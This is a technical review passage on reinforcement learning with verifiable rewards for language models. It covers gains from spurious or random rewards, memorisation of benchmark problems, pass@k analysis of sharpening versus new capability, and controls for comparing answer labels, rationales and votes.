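Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on spurious rewards. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their original weights and tested the model on MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked because training had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86%, while on LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%. (The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked set, so the selection apparently included problems it could often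 solve.)

They also built a detector that reads the model's activity in layer 19 and dampens certain neurons when a problem appears to be memorised. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and none of the 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. Memorisation therefore seems to have contributed to the gain, but most of the new correct answers remained correct. The researchers also treat Minerva as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of Minerva problems word for word in Wu and colleagues' test.

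### Skills the model already had

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. The solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. With true labels, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

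Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which helps explain why a reward that amplifies existing habits doesn't help every model. Code doesn't fully explain the gains. When the researchers withheld rewards from solutions containing Python, the format reward stopped working, but the wrong-label reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500.

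Part of the gain may come from a poor starting prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

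In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced when a model becomes able to benefit from random rewards. They took versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from different points in its original training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning on synthetic word problems. An early version learned almost nothing even with true rewards. In the version from the end of general pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, from a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. In a version from shortly after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

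The eight runs behind that last average varied widely, and the four that reached 59.0% to 77.5% accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding 10 points in only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on identical attempts with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The quality of the attempts can't explain this difference, although the account by Chen, Li and colleagues would require it to. Memorised test problems can't easily explain it either, because the problems were synthetic.

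The gain also depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since neither the reward nor the question contained mathematics, the model was presumably learning to use skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

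### More frequent answers or newly solved problems?

True labels could also work mainly by making existing correct answers more frequent. Comparing pass@k at small and large *k* helps to test this. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At *p* = 0.01, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. Raising *p* to 0.5 adds 49 points to pass@1 but only 8 to pass@256. Training that makes known solutions more frequent therefore mostly raises pass@k at small *k*, while training that makes new problems solvable also raises it at large *k*.

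Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them at between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

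A model can also guess the right answer if it has many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the rationales behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one sound rationale for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The original model also assigned a reasonably high probability to the trained model's solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes a model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

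### Sharpening and coverage

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes self-improvement without outside feedback as sharpening. The model scores its own responses, for example by their probability, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Training on majority votes similarly favors the final answer the model already gives most often.

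Suppose that a model solves one problem 40% of the time, and the correct answer is its most common one. On another problem, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time but gives a particular wrong answer more often. Its average pass@1 is 35% and its average pass@8 is 96%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it solves the first problem every time and the second never. Both averages are then 50%, so pass@1 has risen by 15 points and pass@8 has fallen by 46.

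This argument implies two limits on self-generated signals. The first is coverage, the probability the model already gives to good responses. A good response with probability *q* takes about 1/*q* attempts to find, so sampling is unlikely to find a very rare one. The second is the model's ability to recognise a good response. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this the generation–verification gap in *Mind the Gap*, and measure it by how much accuracy improves when the model filters or reweights its own responses. If a model's attempts are 40% correct on average and the ones it selects are 55% correct, the gap is 15 points. If the gap is zero, the model can't improve by training on its own judgement.

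True labels let a model learn from correct attempts that it would have rejected by its own judgment, but the model still has to write those attempts.

### Can true labels extend the range?

Training can even make a model lose solutions it already had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to problems that the model rarely solves. On these problems, training may settle on a wrong approach before any group of attempts includes a correct one.

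Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real progress. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, a small increase in *p* raises pass@k at a rate of *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1). At *k* = 256, this rate is 256 when *p* is zero but practically zero when *p* is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, further training on it therefore does almost nothing for pass@256, but still makes the model's solutions less varied.

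Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct attempt, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would provide no training signal on such problems, but here each wrong attempt received a reward of −1, so training could discourage failed approaches.

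This suggests that true labels can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. But 256 failed attempts don't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, just as 128 didn't for the hard problems in *POPE*. The untrained model would also solve some of these problems in a second batch of attempts, so a fair comparison has to use that batch as the baseline.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can expand the range of problems the weaker model solves. This is one reason to expect reference solutions to add something that answer labels can't.

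### Controls for comparing kinds of supervision

A comparison between answer labels, rationales and votes needs several controls before it can attribute a gain to the supervision:

| Control | Alternative explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A reward for format only | The model only learned to present its answers correctly |
| A random reward | Training amplified existing habits without using the labels |
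| More than one model family | The result depends on how one family was pretrained |
| Test problems newer than the model | The model recalled problems or answers it had seen |
| pass@k at large *k* | Known solutions became more frequent, but no new problems became solvable |
| Equal compute | One method had more attempts or more training |

The format control matters because the way a program extracts answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The untrained model should also get a good prompt, because otherwise the measured gain from training may include the effect of making up for a bad one.

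Training with random rewards needs several runs, and their average is more informative than the best run. For methods that show the model a reference solution, the closest equivalent to a random reward is a solution to a different problem, as in some of the self-distillation experiments.

Testing on a second model family is especially important for majority voting. Shao and colleagues found that test-time training on votes often failed to help models other than Qwen. But Zuo and colleagues also reported gains for Llama-3.1-8B, so the training setup evidently matters too.

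Testing on new problems is safer than searching for memorised ones, since a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Pass@k comparisons need the same number of attempts for each model, and someone should read a sample of the rationales to catch lucky guesses.

Equal compute is the hardest control to define. In one comparison on the same problems, GRPO used more than a hundred times as much GPU time as self-distillation, so matching the number of steps was not enough to equalize compute. The choice of budget can also change the result. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, stopping after five passes instead of 20 would have lowered pass@1 by 0.4 points and raised pass@256 by 4.6 points. Comparing methods at several points in training is therefore better than comparing only their final scores.
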